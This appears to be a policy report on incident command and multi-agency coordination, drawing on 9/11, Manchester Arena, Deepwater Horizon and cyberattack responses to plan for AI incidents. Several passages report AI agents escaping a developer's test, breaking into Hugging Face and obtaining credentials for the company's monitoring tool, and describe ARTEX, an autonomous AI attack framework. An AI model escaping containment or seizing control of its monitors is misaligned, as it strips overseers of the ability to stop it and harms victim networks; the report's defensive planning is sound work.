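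Of the four hijackings on September 11, controllers recognised United 93's the fastest, but the FAA took the longest to notify the military about it. At 9:36 the FAA's Cleveland centre asked the national Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby military base itself. The Command Center replied that people much higher up had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later it asked FAA headquarters about fighters. An official there answered that everybody had just left the room, and headquarters never requested the fighters.

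Conference calls did not help. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started one before 9:30, but until at least 10:00 none included the right people from both the FAA and the military. The FAA representative who finally joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

### The order to land every aircraft

The FAA moved much faster when it could act alone. At 9:25 a Command Center manager asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. Executives were still discussing it when the Command Center gave the order. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

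Sliney could do this because the Command Center had the information, the expertise and a direct line to the people who would carry out the order. Controllers tell pilots to land every day, and pilots obey. A mistaken order would have stranded passengers and lost the airlines a lot of money, but the planes could have taken off again. Shooting down an airliner can't be undone, and the military understood that only the president or the Defense Secretary could order it.

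The landing order also did nothing to stop the hijackers. Three of their planes had already crashed, and the passengers of the fourth fought back. Faster notice to the military might not have saved anyone either, since nine minutes' warning of American 11 was too little to intercept it. Sliney's order is still a reason to give the people closest to an event the power to take safe, reversible steps. In an AI incident, those people usually work for the developer, so their position differs from that of an FAA official.

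### A simple model of handoffs

The figures in this model are invented to illustrate how delays combine. Nobody has measured them for AI incidents.

Suppose five agencies must deal with a case, and each one leaves it waiting for three hours before doing an hour's work. If agency *i* waits *w*ᵢ hours and works *x*ᵢ hours, a chain of *n* agencies takes the sum:

T = (w₁ + x₁) + (w₂ + x₂) + … + (wₙ + xₙ)

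If five agencies handle a case in turn, and each takes three hours to start and one hour to do its work, the case takes 5 × (3 + 1) = 20 hours, of which 15 are waiting. Doubling every agency's working speed would save two and a half hours, while halving the waits would save seven and a half. If all five could handle the case in parallel, it would take only as long as the slowest agency, which here is four hours. Often one agency has to finish before the others can begin, for example because it must work out which model was involved. If the other four then worked in parallel, the case would take eight hours.

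Delay costs more when the harm is growing. If harm doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *T* hours multiplies it by 2^(T/d). With a doubling time of four hours:

| Arrangement | Time | Harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five agencies in sequence | 20 hours | 32 |
| One agency, then four at once | 8 hours | 4 |
| All five at once | 4 hours | 2 |

Messages also lose content when people pass them on, as happened to FBI headquarters' message about Moussaoui in September 2001. If each handoff preserves the full message with probability 0.9, a chain of five handoffs preserves it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Adding a second, independent chain of five raises the chance that at least one full copy arrives to 1 − (1 − 0.59)², or about 0.83. Cutting the original chain to two handoffs raises it to 0.81 and needs fewer people. If the sender messages all five agencies directly, the chance that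 every agency gets the full message is still 0.59, but a lost copy leaves only one agency uninformed, whereas in a chain it also leaves every later agency uninformed.

The number of links between agencies also matters. Eight agencies that all deal directly with each other need 28 links (8 × 7 / 2), but only eight if they all report to one hub. Someone has to keep the phone numbers and agreements for each link up to date. On 11 September 2001, the Boston air traffic control centre tried to call a fighter base in Atlantic City that the military no longer used for alert duty.

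### Where the model misleads

Real handoffs do not fail independently. On 11 September, news of United 175 got stuck because the few managers handling both hijackings were already overloaded with American 11. Two routes for reporting an AI incident could fail together if both ended at the same duty officer, or if both used an email system that an AI agent had broken into. The 0.83 is therefore an upper limit for most pairs of real routes, although there are still good arguments for deliberate duplication between agencies.

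A hub can also fail, which cuts off every agency that relies on it. In 2001, FAA headquarters was the hub for military requests, and the Pentagon's operators struggled to reach the FAA, partly because they had trouble finding secure phone numbers. Even a working hub adds a step, since messages between agencies have to pass through it.

The parallel figure is also too optimistic because it assumes that every agency responds equally quickly, when often one is delayed. If each of five agencies has a 10% chance of taking a whole day to answer, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A plan that needs all five answers before anyone acts will often be slow, so officials should decide in advance which answers they can do without.

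Some delays are useful because agencies use the time to check information. At 9:21 on 11 September, the FAA told the air defenders that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, though it had crashed 35 minutes earlier. The air defenders launched fighters from Langley in Virginia to intercept it. Because of a further mix-up over the flight plan, the jets flew east over the ocean and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The air defenders also ordered fighters after Delta 1989, which had not been hijacked. Taking a few minutes to confirm the report about American 11 might have kept the Langley jets available, though the air defenders had no other target for them at the time.

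Exponential growth is the weakest assumption. If harm doubled every four hours, it would be 262,144 times its starting level by New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. Almost nothing can keep growing like that, because attackers run out of victims or defenders notice. Hugging Face had stopped OpenAI's agents a week before the two companies compared evidence, so the delay did not multiply the damage there, though it left OpenAI's tests running. Other harms happen all at once, such as the theft of a model's weights. After the weights have been copied, officials who respond in two hours may be no better able to limit the harm than officials who respond in ten, but a warning just before the theft could prevent it.

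### How fast AI-enabled attacks move

The best evidence on speed comes from attacks that people started with AI tools, not from control incidents. One tool, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and its developer said it was for authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, warned that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

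A single agency in the model above spends three hours waiting, and every statutory deadline for reporting AI incidents is far longer than that. But the three-hour figure applies to some intrusions and is not typical, and an intruder with privileged access may need more time to do serious damage.

Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that intruders using such tools give up stealth for speed. Their bursts of traffic can set off alarms, but the FBI warned that defenders then have little time to coordinate a response before the attackers reach their goal. If three agencies must each confirm an alarm before anyone disconnects a server, the early warning may be useless.

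Stopping one model would not stop ARTEX, because users can connect it to models from many companies. The FBI found that users most often chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The tool's developer took it down on 8 October, but copies were already circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. To contain an attack, officials would often have to work with the victims, one network at a time.

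It is harder to say how common such attacks are. CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, but according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), it did not name the targeted agencies or say who was responsible.

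Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The NCSC also thinks that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. For a small organisation, fixing old security gaps may do more good than responding an hour faster, and it requires no coordination.

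### Steps that cannot wait for a meeting

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker can exploit a vulnerability without anyone's permission, but a defender who wants to disconnect a server may need the consent of everyone who relies on it.

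In an AI incident, the steps that most need speed are mostly cheap to undo, with a few exceptions:

| Step | Who can take it | Cost of doing it by mistake | Wait for a meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a test agent's network access | Developer | Lost hours of testing | No |
| Copy the logs and the machines' memory | Developer, victim | Some staff time | No |
| Replace stolen passwords and keys | Victim, developer | Brief lockouts | No |
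| Warn the likely next victims | FBI, CISA | Wasted checks, less trust in the next warning | No |
| Disconnect a system that runs a hospital or water plant | Its operator | Possible danger to the public | Only for a quick safety check |
| Withdraw a model from every customer | Developer, sometimes on government orders | Customers lose a tool they may use for defence | Yes, briefly |
| Publicly name a culprit | Government | A false accusation | Yes |
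| Restart the agents | Developer's executives | A second escape | Yes |

A fast response can destroy evidence. In July, OpenAI's staff erased the agents' message board when they rebuilt a compromised server. Isolating a machine from the network is often better than wiping it, because investigators can still examine its contents. CISA advises organisations to practise copying disks and memory quickly, so that they don't have to choose between stopping an intruder and finding out what it did.

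Government agencies can save the most time by warning other victims, because one company rarely knows who else is under attack. The FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign, on 30 November, partly because many victims contact the bureau only once an attack is over. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that CISA and NSA experts are taking part. Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division told companies that the sooner they call, the sooner the bureau can warn others (Constantin's *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, 2026). Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act.

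That fourth company may be a small water utility with one person on duty at 2 a.m. As Thomas pointed out, that person has to know what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. A faster warning helps little if they still have to wake a manager and then search for a wiring diagram.

### Advance delegation and automatic stops

One way to avoid the wait is to get permission before the emergency, rather than improvise it as General Arnold had to in 2001. CISA asks organisations to name people who may take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the FBI's campaign similarly urges companies to settle who can approve steps that might interrupt critical services.

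Delegated authority is only useful if its limits are clear. At an AI developer, it might let the on-call engineer suspend any internal test for up to 12 hours without first proving that something is wrong. The engineer would have to tell management and a government duty desk within the hour, and management would then have to decide whether to extend the pause. The engineer should not be punished for a reasonable false alarm, or engineers won't use the authority.

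The operator can also let software act first, so that an alert gets a response even when nobody answers it. OpenAI planned to do this after July for alerts that staff leave unresolved. In June, its responders saw strange network activity, but the test kept running because it would stop only if someone decided to stop it.

Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability *p*, waiting for approval when it is genuine causes a loss *L*, and stopping when it is false causes a loss *C*. Stopping at once is better on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). For an internal test where a needless pause costs $10,000 and a missed escape costs $1 million, it makes sense to stop even if only one alarm in 100 is real. At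 a water plant where a needless shutdown could do as much harm as the attack, it makes sense to stop at once only if the alarm is more likely right than wrong.

Staff also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. If a developer ran 30,000 agents and its monitor stopped one in a thousand by mistake, 30 agents would be stopped unnecessarily. That is tolerable if each stop affects only one agent, but if each stop halts the whole experiment, engineers will soon want to make the monitor less sensitive.

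The Colonial Pipeline shutdown shows how disruptive a cautious stop can be outside a laboratory. In May 2021 an employee of the company, which carries fuel to much of the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer shortly before 5 a.m. The control room had standing authority to stop the pipeline, and by 6:10 it had shut down all 5,500 miles, as the chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told senators. Investigators found no sign that the hackers had reached the systems that control the pipeline. The company began restarting it five days later, and by then drivers across the Southeast were queuing for petrol. The decision to stop was reasonable, because the control room could not have known at 6 a.m. how far the hackers had got. But a plan for stopping quickly should also cover how to check the systems and restart them.

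The FBI distinguishes between the two kinds of step. It wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but to keep human approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The bureau also warns against blocking suspicious internet addresses without checking them. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) explains that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last week may now belong to a harmless service. A hospital that automatically blocked every suspicious address could cut itself off from a supplier.

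Britain's NCSC is more cautious about handing defence to AI. Martin reported that Chismon thinks autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. A simple rule, such as cutting the connection whenever a sealed test reaches the internet, involves much less judgement than letting an AI system decide how to fight an intruder, and engineers can test the rule beforehand.

A simple rule can fail if the agent can interfere with it. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A developer therefore has to run the stop from machines its agents cannot reach, and somebody has to check regularly that it works.

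## Incident command: one temporary structure for many agencies

One engineer can cut an AI agent's connection, but when an incident involves several organisations, someone has to coordinate their work. The most widely used method is the incident command system, a standard temporary hierarchy in which people from different organisations take set roles for one emergency, then return to their usual jobs. American fire services invented it for wildfires, and police forces, hospitals and the Coast Guard now use it too.

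### From California's wildfires to a national system

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could but had trouble communicating. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* lists other problems: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies used different terms, and nobody was sure who had authority over whom. The worst problem was probably unclear or missing objectives.

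Congress paid for research into a better method, and in 1972 state, county and city fire agencies joined the Forest Service in a programme called FIRESCOPE. They agreed on common terms in 1976, tried parts of the system on real fires in 1978, and were using it widely across Southern California by 1981. It later became the model for the National Incident Management System, according to Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*. Since the mid-2000s, state and local governments have had to adopt the national system to get federal preparedness grants.

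### How the system works

The first qualified person to reach an emergency takes command, however junior. That person hands over when someone better suited to command arrives, ideally after a face-to-face briefing, and everyone on site learns who is now in charge. When several organisations have legal responsibility, their commanders can form a unified command. The commanders set joint objectives and approve one plan, but each organisation keeps its own legal powers.

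Command is the first of five functions. Operations does the work, such as fighting the fire. Planning tracks the situation and works out what may happen next. Logistics finds people, equipment and food, and finance and administration keeps track of costs and contracts. At a small fire, one officer may do all five jobs, then appoint someone to each as the fire grows.

Each supervisor directs about five people, and rarely more than seven. If a commander has five subordinates, each of them has five, and each of those has five more, the commander is responsible for 155 people but gives orders to only five. Everyone also has to use the same words for the same things. Some fire departments used "tanker" to mean a lorry carrying water, while others used it to mean an aircraft.

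The commander also sets written objectives for each operational period, often a 12-hour shift. Planning staff turn these into a list of who will do what, with which equipment and on which radio channel, so the next shift doesn't have to rely on word of mouth.

### Three evacuations at the Pentagon

After American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, Arlington County's fire department was responsible for the fire, the FBI for the crime scene and the military for the building. The county's after-action report describes how the three shared the site.

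The fire department had a commander in place within minutes. Its chief, Edward Plaugher, gave the job to his assistant, James Schwartz, so that Plaugher could deal with the press and outside officials. Special Agent Chris Combs reported to Schwartz as the FBI's first representative. Combs was a former New York firefighter who had taught at the area's fire academies, and he and Schwartz already knew each other well.

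Within 24 hours, Schwartz had to decide three times whether to clear the site because of an approaching aircraft. At about 10:15 a.m. Combs told him another hijacked airliner was 20 minutes away. The FBI's Washington office had heard this from the FAA, and Combs confirmed it with the nearby airport's control tower over an airport firefighter's radio. Schwartz ordered everyone to shelter under a highway overpass, and the firefighters had to cover the length of five football fields in full gear to reach it. He passed on each update until Combs told him the plane had crashed in Pennsylvania, and then sent the crews back.

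Around noon a more senior FBI official took over, set up the bureau's command post in another building and kept Combs with him. At about 2 p.m., and again the next morning, the control tower warned county dispatchers of an unidentified aircraft heading for the Pentagon. Schwartz had no senior FBI official beside him who could check the warnings, so he evacuated the site both times. One plane was carrying the Attorney General and the other the head of FEMA, both with fighter escorts. The evacuations interrupted the firefighting and wore out the crews. Combs rejoined Schwartz on 13 September.

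The county's report calls the first warning valid and the other two invalid, and recommends keeping a senior FBI official at the command post at all times. In hindsight, the first evacuation was unnecessary too. The report puts the crash of United 93 at 10:37, but the 9/11 Commission later established that the plane had gone down at 10:03, before Combs gave his warning. Combs's presence did not guarantee current information, but he could trace a warning to its source and find out when the danger had passed.

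At 6 p.m. on the first day, Schwartz gathered every organisation on site, explained how the system worked and announced a unified command with the police, the FBI, the Defense Department and FEMA, in which the fire department kept final authority. Its members met four times a day. After ten days the fire department handed command to the FBI, which had more than 700 agents collecting evidence there, and a week later the military took back control. No responder died or was seriously hurt. Firehouse's *9/11 Report Cites Need For Unified Command* notes that the region's fire departments trained together and used incident command almost every day for ordinary fires and accidents.

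The arrangement was under most strain when people worked outside it. County dispatchers had asked neighbouring departments to hold a set number of crews at a waiting area. The District of Columbia's fire department instead went straight to the Pentagon with a contingent about three times the size requested, and it stayed independent of Schwartz's command throughout. Radio channels were so crowded that messengers on foot became the most reliable way to communicate. Some subordinate leaders wore the same blue vest as the incident commander, so firefighters sometimes mistook them for Schwartz.

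### Two departments in New York

New York's fire department also used incident command. The department reported that its first chief on the scene had a command post in the lobby of the North Tower by about 8:50, four minutes after the plane hit. But no working command covered both the fire and police departments.

In July 2001 Mayor Rudy Giuliani updated a city directive that named one agency as incident commander for each type of emergency, according to Citizendium's *9-11 Attack in New York*. But the 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror* found that the two departments still considered their operations independent of each other.

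As a result, the fire chiefs inside the North Tower never received warnings from police helicopter crews, who could see the upper floors. After the South Tower fell at 9:59, the helicopter crews warned over police radio that the North Tower might fall too. The chiefs had already ordered their firefighters out, but many did not hear the order, or heard it without learning that the other tower had collapsed. The North Tower fell at 10:28.

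The chiefs also struggled to track their own people. City Limits' *Out of 9/11 Tragedy Came Change for FDNY* reports that the department sent 61% of the city's engine companies, and commanders tracked them using only magnets on a suitcase-sized whiteboard. Only four units went without orders, but dispatchers sent more units than the commanders had requested, and many crews skipped the waiting areas and went straight to the towers.

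Comparing the two sites overstates the benefit of incident command. At the Pentagon, crews fought a fire in a five-storey building on open ground. Crews in New York had to climb towers of 110 floors, and only 102 minutes passed between the first impact and the second collapse, as the Commission's *Analysis* points out. The Commission thought there were too many variables to estimate how many deaths the lack of coordination had caused. It concluded that the lack of coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians, but that incident command had failed to give the agencies a shared understanding of what was happening.

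### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena, at the end of a pop concert. Britain does not put its emergency services under one commander. Each service keeps its own, and under joint principles known as JESIP the commanders are supposed to meet in one place, talk to each other and assess the risks together. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) reconstructed what they did instead:

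| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | The bomb explodes |
| 22:53 | The first paramedic enters the foyer |
| 22:54 | The first fire engine from the nearest station reaches another fire station, three miles from the arena |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the foyer |
| 00:15 | Police tell the fire service that they have declared a possible gun attack |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the arena complex |
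| 00:57 | Greater Manchester Police declares a major incident |
| 01:16 | The two police forces involved agree which of them is in the lead |

ITV's *Arena inquiry* (2021) gives the fire service's usual time to reach an emergency as six minutes. The service's duty liaison officer, Andy Berry, believed that armed terrorists might be on the loose, and he turned down a police inspector's suggestion to meet in a car park near the arena, choosing a distant fire station instead. According to The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’*, fire engines driving away from the arena passed ambulances heading towards it. Berry was effectively in charge of the fire response while he drove 20 miles from home, and he got lost on the way.

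Much of the plan depended on one police inspector, Dale Sexton, the force's duty officer. He had to direct the armed police and was also supposed to tell the other services that he had declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by roaming gunmen. He did not tell them, and later said this was deliberate because he feared they would hold their people back from the foyer. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, concluded that Sexton had too much to do and overlooked it.

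The force should have anticipated this. A duty officer had also been overwhelmed in an exercise in May 2016, and an inspector warned an assistant chief constable about the problem the same year. By the night of the bombing, the force had three different Operation Plato plans, and officers disagreed about which one to follow. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) lists these findings.

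The services also had no other way to communicate without going through Sexton. The control rooms had no shared radio channel, and nobody set up a forward command post (Jacques, 2022, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). The transport police, whose officers were first on the scene, had no direct line to the other services. Their control room had to dial 999 and wait in the queue with the public, This Is Lancashire reported. Senior fire officers could have stepped in when Berry could not reach Sexton, but they held back. Saunders described this as an aversion "not to danger but to stepping outside of their role".

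The police commander in the foyer thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, and so did the armed officers and the one paramedic there in the first 44 minutes. Knowing this would have brought the firefighters in, but none of the services asked the police commander. Saunders concluded that one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better.

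JESIP had failed before, and at one point Saunders suggested abandoning it. Witnesses persuaded him that it was still the best approach, and he called for more practice of the right sort. The type of practice matters because Greater Manchester Police had already held more than 100 relevant exercises in two years. In *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel apologised for the response and described practical changes the fire service has since made, including a shared radio channel and a fire liaison officer who works beside the police duty officer.

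### What researchers know about incident command

In a study of a large Californian fire department published in 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that incident command could be much more flexible than its organisation chart suggests. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as a fire changed, moved people between roles, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, even if that person was junior. Crews could improvise, within limits. Schwartz was similarly flexible at the Pentagon. At about 1 p.m. he asked a visiting fire chief to run planning, then an hour later made him the contact for the federal rescue teams instead.

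In a 2009 paper on several American crises, Donald Moynihan argued that an incident command is also a network, because its members still belong to separate organisations with their own bosses and aims. Formal authority is therefore not enough, and commanders also rely on trust that they usually have to build before the emergency.

Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006) studied nine disasters where the federal government sent urban search-and-rescue teams. They found that incident command worked best when the responders already formed a community, when the tasks were routine for them, and when few improvised groups or volunteers took part. They considered it a partial solution, useful for some organisations in some disasters.

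Jessica Jensen and Steven Thompson reviewed the literature in 2016 and found too few empirical studies to show how consistently responders use incident command or how much it improves a response. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, which supporters can interpret in the system's favour by crediting it with the success at the Pentagon and blaming the failure in New York on departments that didn't use it properly. To test the system fairly, researchers would need to compare similar emergencies with and without it, but large disasters are rarely similar enough.

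### BP's place in the Deepwater Horizon command

Responders to an AI incident need the developer's help, whereas a fire commander can usually put out a fire without the building's owner. Oil spill responders have long had a similar problem of relying on the company involved. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days.

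Under the national plan for oil spills, the polluter, or "responsible party", pays for the clean-up and the Coast Guard directs it, according to Defense Media Network. The unified command brought together the federal government, four states and BP, according to *Unified Command*, a page from IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association. Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over the federal response to Hurricane Katrina, became National Incident Commander and dealt with other agencies, politicians and the press.

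IADC's *BP's Role* reports that most government responders had a BP counterpart, and that a BP employee sometimes supervised Coast Guard staff. The government had little choice but to rely on BP, because it had neither the equipment nor the engineers to work on a well a mile underwater. But BP had no tested way to stop the leak quickly. The one proven method, drilling a relief well, would take months.

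The U.S. Coast Guard's own review, published in January 2011, was fairly positive. Bud's Offshore Energy (2011), a blog on offshore drilling, highlights the review's findings that BP and Coast Guard staff had worked effectively together and that there was no evidence of collusion. The review's vice-chairman, Carlton Moore, said the organisation had worked well, although much of the public thought otherwise (JOIFF's *Incident Report*). A separate Coast Guard presentation, *Incident Command System Major Lessons Learned during Deepwater Horizon*, calls incident command "generally effective" but lists gaps in training and information management.

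The planning had been much worse. The system had dealt with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, according to the *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, but neither government nor industry had prepared properly for an uncontrolled leak from a drilling operation. Federal regulators had approved a BP response plan for the Gulf that discussed how to protect walruses, which don't live there.

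BP had a conflict of interest because its fines depended partly on how much oil escaped, and it also had the best view of the leak. The first official estimate was 1,000 barrels a day, and the next, which stood for weeks, was 5,000. Government scientists eventually put the flow at more than 50,000. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by giving it false and misleading information about the rate. The low figures may also have slowed the response, because some of the methods BP tried were unlikely to work against such a strong flow.

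The government gradually brought in its own experts. Energy Secretary Steven Chu led a team of scientists who checked BP's plans, and BP came to need federal approval for major steps. When BP closed a new cap on the well on 15 July, the pressure was lower than expected, which could have meant that oil was leaking into the rock below. Some of the government's scientists wanted to reopen the cap. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey worked overnight on a model of the reservoir and found a harmless explanation for the low pressure, so the cap stayed shut and the leak ended.

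### What a command for an AI incident could look like

Suppose an agent has escaped from a developer's test and broken into a software firm, and the developer has realised that the agent is its own. The on-call engineer is the first incident commander, and cuts off the agent's access. When the logs show that it has reached outside networks, the developer calls a federal duty desk, and the command becomes a unified one. No federal plan assigns the roles, but they could look like this:

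| Function | Who might lead it | First tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The developer, the FBI and CISA together | Agree on objectives, decide who speaks to the public |
| Operations | The developer's head of security, with a team at each victim | Stop the agents, block their routes, replace stolen passwords |
| Planning | CAISI, with advice from the NSA | Map where the agents have been, predict what they could do next |
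| Logistics | CISA | Find secure phones, spare computers and help for small victims |
| Finance and administration | A manager or lawyer from each organisation | Record costs, orders and access to confidential data |

Responders would have no scene to drive to, so the command post would be an open conference call and a shared written log, both of which should run on equipment that the AI agents can't reach. The first operational period might last four hours instead of twelve. Its objectives could be to find and stop every copy of the AI agent, send the FBI a list of the addresses it contacted, and copy the evidence before anyone rebuilds a server. If 50 companies were affected, they could not all join the command, so one liaison officer would have to speak for them. Once the AI agents had stopped, the FBI could take over command for the investigation, as it did at the Pentagon.

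The oil-spill model depends on a law that has no equivalent for AI. If a polluter responds badly, the Coast Guard can hire its own contractors, pay them from a federal fund and bill the polluter. An AI developer would join the command voluntarily and could leave on its lawyers' advice. Even if the government had the legal power to take over, it would have few people who could run the developer's model.

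Officials also usually know whose well is leaking, but in July 2026 nobody knew for a week whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. When oil of unknown origin washes up, the Coast Guard can use money from the fund to start the cleanup and later match samples to a ship. An AI command might similarly have to start with the victim and the FBI, and add the developer once someone identifies it.

The number of escaped agents and what they did would be the equivalent of BP's flow rate. The developer would make the first count, and a high number could lose it customers and lead to lawsuits. An outside team from CAISI or METR could make its own count from the raw logs, but this would require an agreement made before the incident. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026) proposes that agencies' contracts for AI and autonomous systems give investigators timely access to the vendor's records. Such a clause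 would not cover a developer's internal tests unless the government explicitly included them.

Criminal investigations make it harder for companies and agencies to cooperate. The Justice Department announced a criminal investigation of the spill on 1 June 2010, while BP's staff were still working in the command. An AI developer's engineers may say less on a call if they think an FBI agent is collecting evidence against their employer. The FBI could assign different people to the response and to any investigation of the developer, but it would still need rules on what the two groups may tell each other.

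An AI incident would meet few of the conditions that Buck, Trainor and Aguirre identified. Model engineers, FBI agents and NSA analysts do not regularly work together, and the problems will often be new to all of them. The fire departments around Washington practiced on ordinary fires, and an AI developer could use minor losses of control during testing in the same way. Even a half-hour call about some of these incidents would let its engineers and a federal duty officer learn each other's names, terms and limits.

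## Standing groups and decision rules agreed before the crisis

Agencies that cannot agree on a common commander have two other ways to coordinate. They can set up a standing group, so that the people who must work together in an emergency already know each other. They can also agree in advance on who must approve a drastic step. The United States has had a plan for using such groups in cyberattacks since 2016, and an approval rule for failing banks since 1991.

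### Separate leads for one cyberattack

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response to a serious cyberattack by task. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads on investigating the attacker, linking related cases and trying to disrupt the operation. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads on helping the victim and finding others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and the victim runs its own recovery.

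CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016) sets out how these leads work together. In a "significant" incident, they can form a unified coordination group, a temporary body that agrees on shared objectives and one plan. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Senior national security officials can order a group, or two or more agencies can ask for one. A group also forms if the incident affects a company that Homeland Security has listed as one whose failure could be catastrophic.

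Nobody commands the group, and each agency keeps its own powers and leadership. Companies join voluntarily, ideally sending someone who can commit staff and money. Membership gives no one new legal powers, but members find out at the same time what the others know and intend. The plan requires the first agency that learns of an incident to notify the others rapidly. In July 2026 that agency was probably the FBI. The main public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in do not mention a unified coordination group.

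PPD-41 is better suited to attacks by foreign hackers than to escaped AI agents. In a control incident, the FBI might be investigating the developer while CISA needs help from the same developer's engineers. No agency is in charge of assessing what the model can do, which is CAISI's field. Federal responders also generally leave it to the affected company to warn other companies, and a developer whose agents have broken into several firms has a reason to delay those warnings. Officials could fix much of this without a new law by naming a lead agency for assessing the model and letting CISA warn victims without waiting for the developer.

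### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in an update to Orion, a program made by SolarWinds that many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, used the back door to get deeper into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion on the night the news broke. A few days later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a unified coordination group, which the NSA supported.

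That group was still working in March 2021, when Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The agencies then formed a second group. While the second group was active, the FBI got a court's permission to delete back doors from hundreds of private servers. CISA had no power to delete them itself. The White House stood down both groups on 19 April.

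GAO reviewed the two responses in January 2022. Agencies reported that one central forum had improved coordination and that working with companies had made the response more efficient. The Exchange group had involved companies more fully than earlier groups. But agencies also said that sharing information with each other was slow and difficult. Some had kept much less log data than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

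This is moderately good evidence that the groups helped. It consists mostly of the agencies' views of their own work, and GAO had no similar attack handled without a group for comparison. The greater role for companies in the second response suggests that officials learned from the first, though Exchange was also an easier case because Microsoft could offer a patch from the first day. In both cases the group could start only after somebody had noticed the hackers, which took well over a year in the SolarWinds case.

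### How private experts contained Conficker

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread between Windows computers, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm chose the addresses and began to register them before its creators could, some with their own money.

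By February 2009 these researchers had formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, security firms, registries (the companies that run internet domains) and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system. In March the worm's creators released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across 110 domains, most of them national ones such as .uk or .cn. The group had about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block the addresses. Most cooperated, and 1 April passed quietly.

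In a 2011 report funded by Homeland Security, the group counted this as its main success, because the worm's creators never gained control of the whole network. Its main failure was that it could not clean the infected machines, and millions still carried the worm in 2010. The creators also updated some machines by having infected computers pass files directly to each other.

Members complained that US officials took the group's information and gave little back, and one described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Officials may have had reasons they could not share, such as a criminal investigation. The government's low profile may even have helped, since registries in some countries might have hesitated to act on a US request. But experts who get nothing in return have less reason to contact officials next time.

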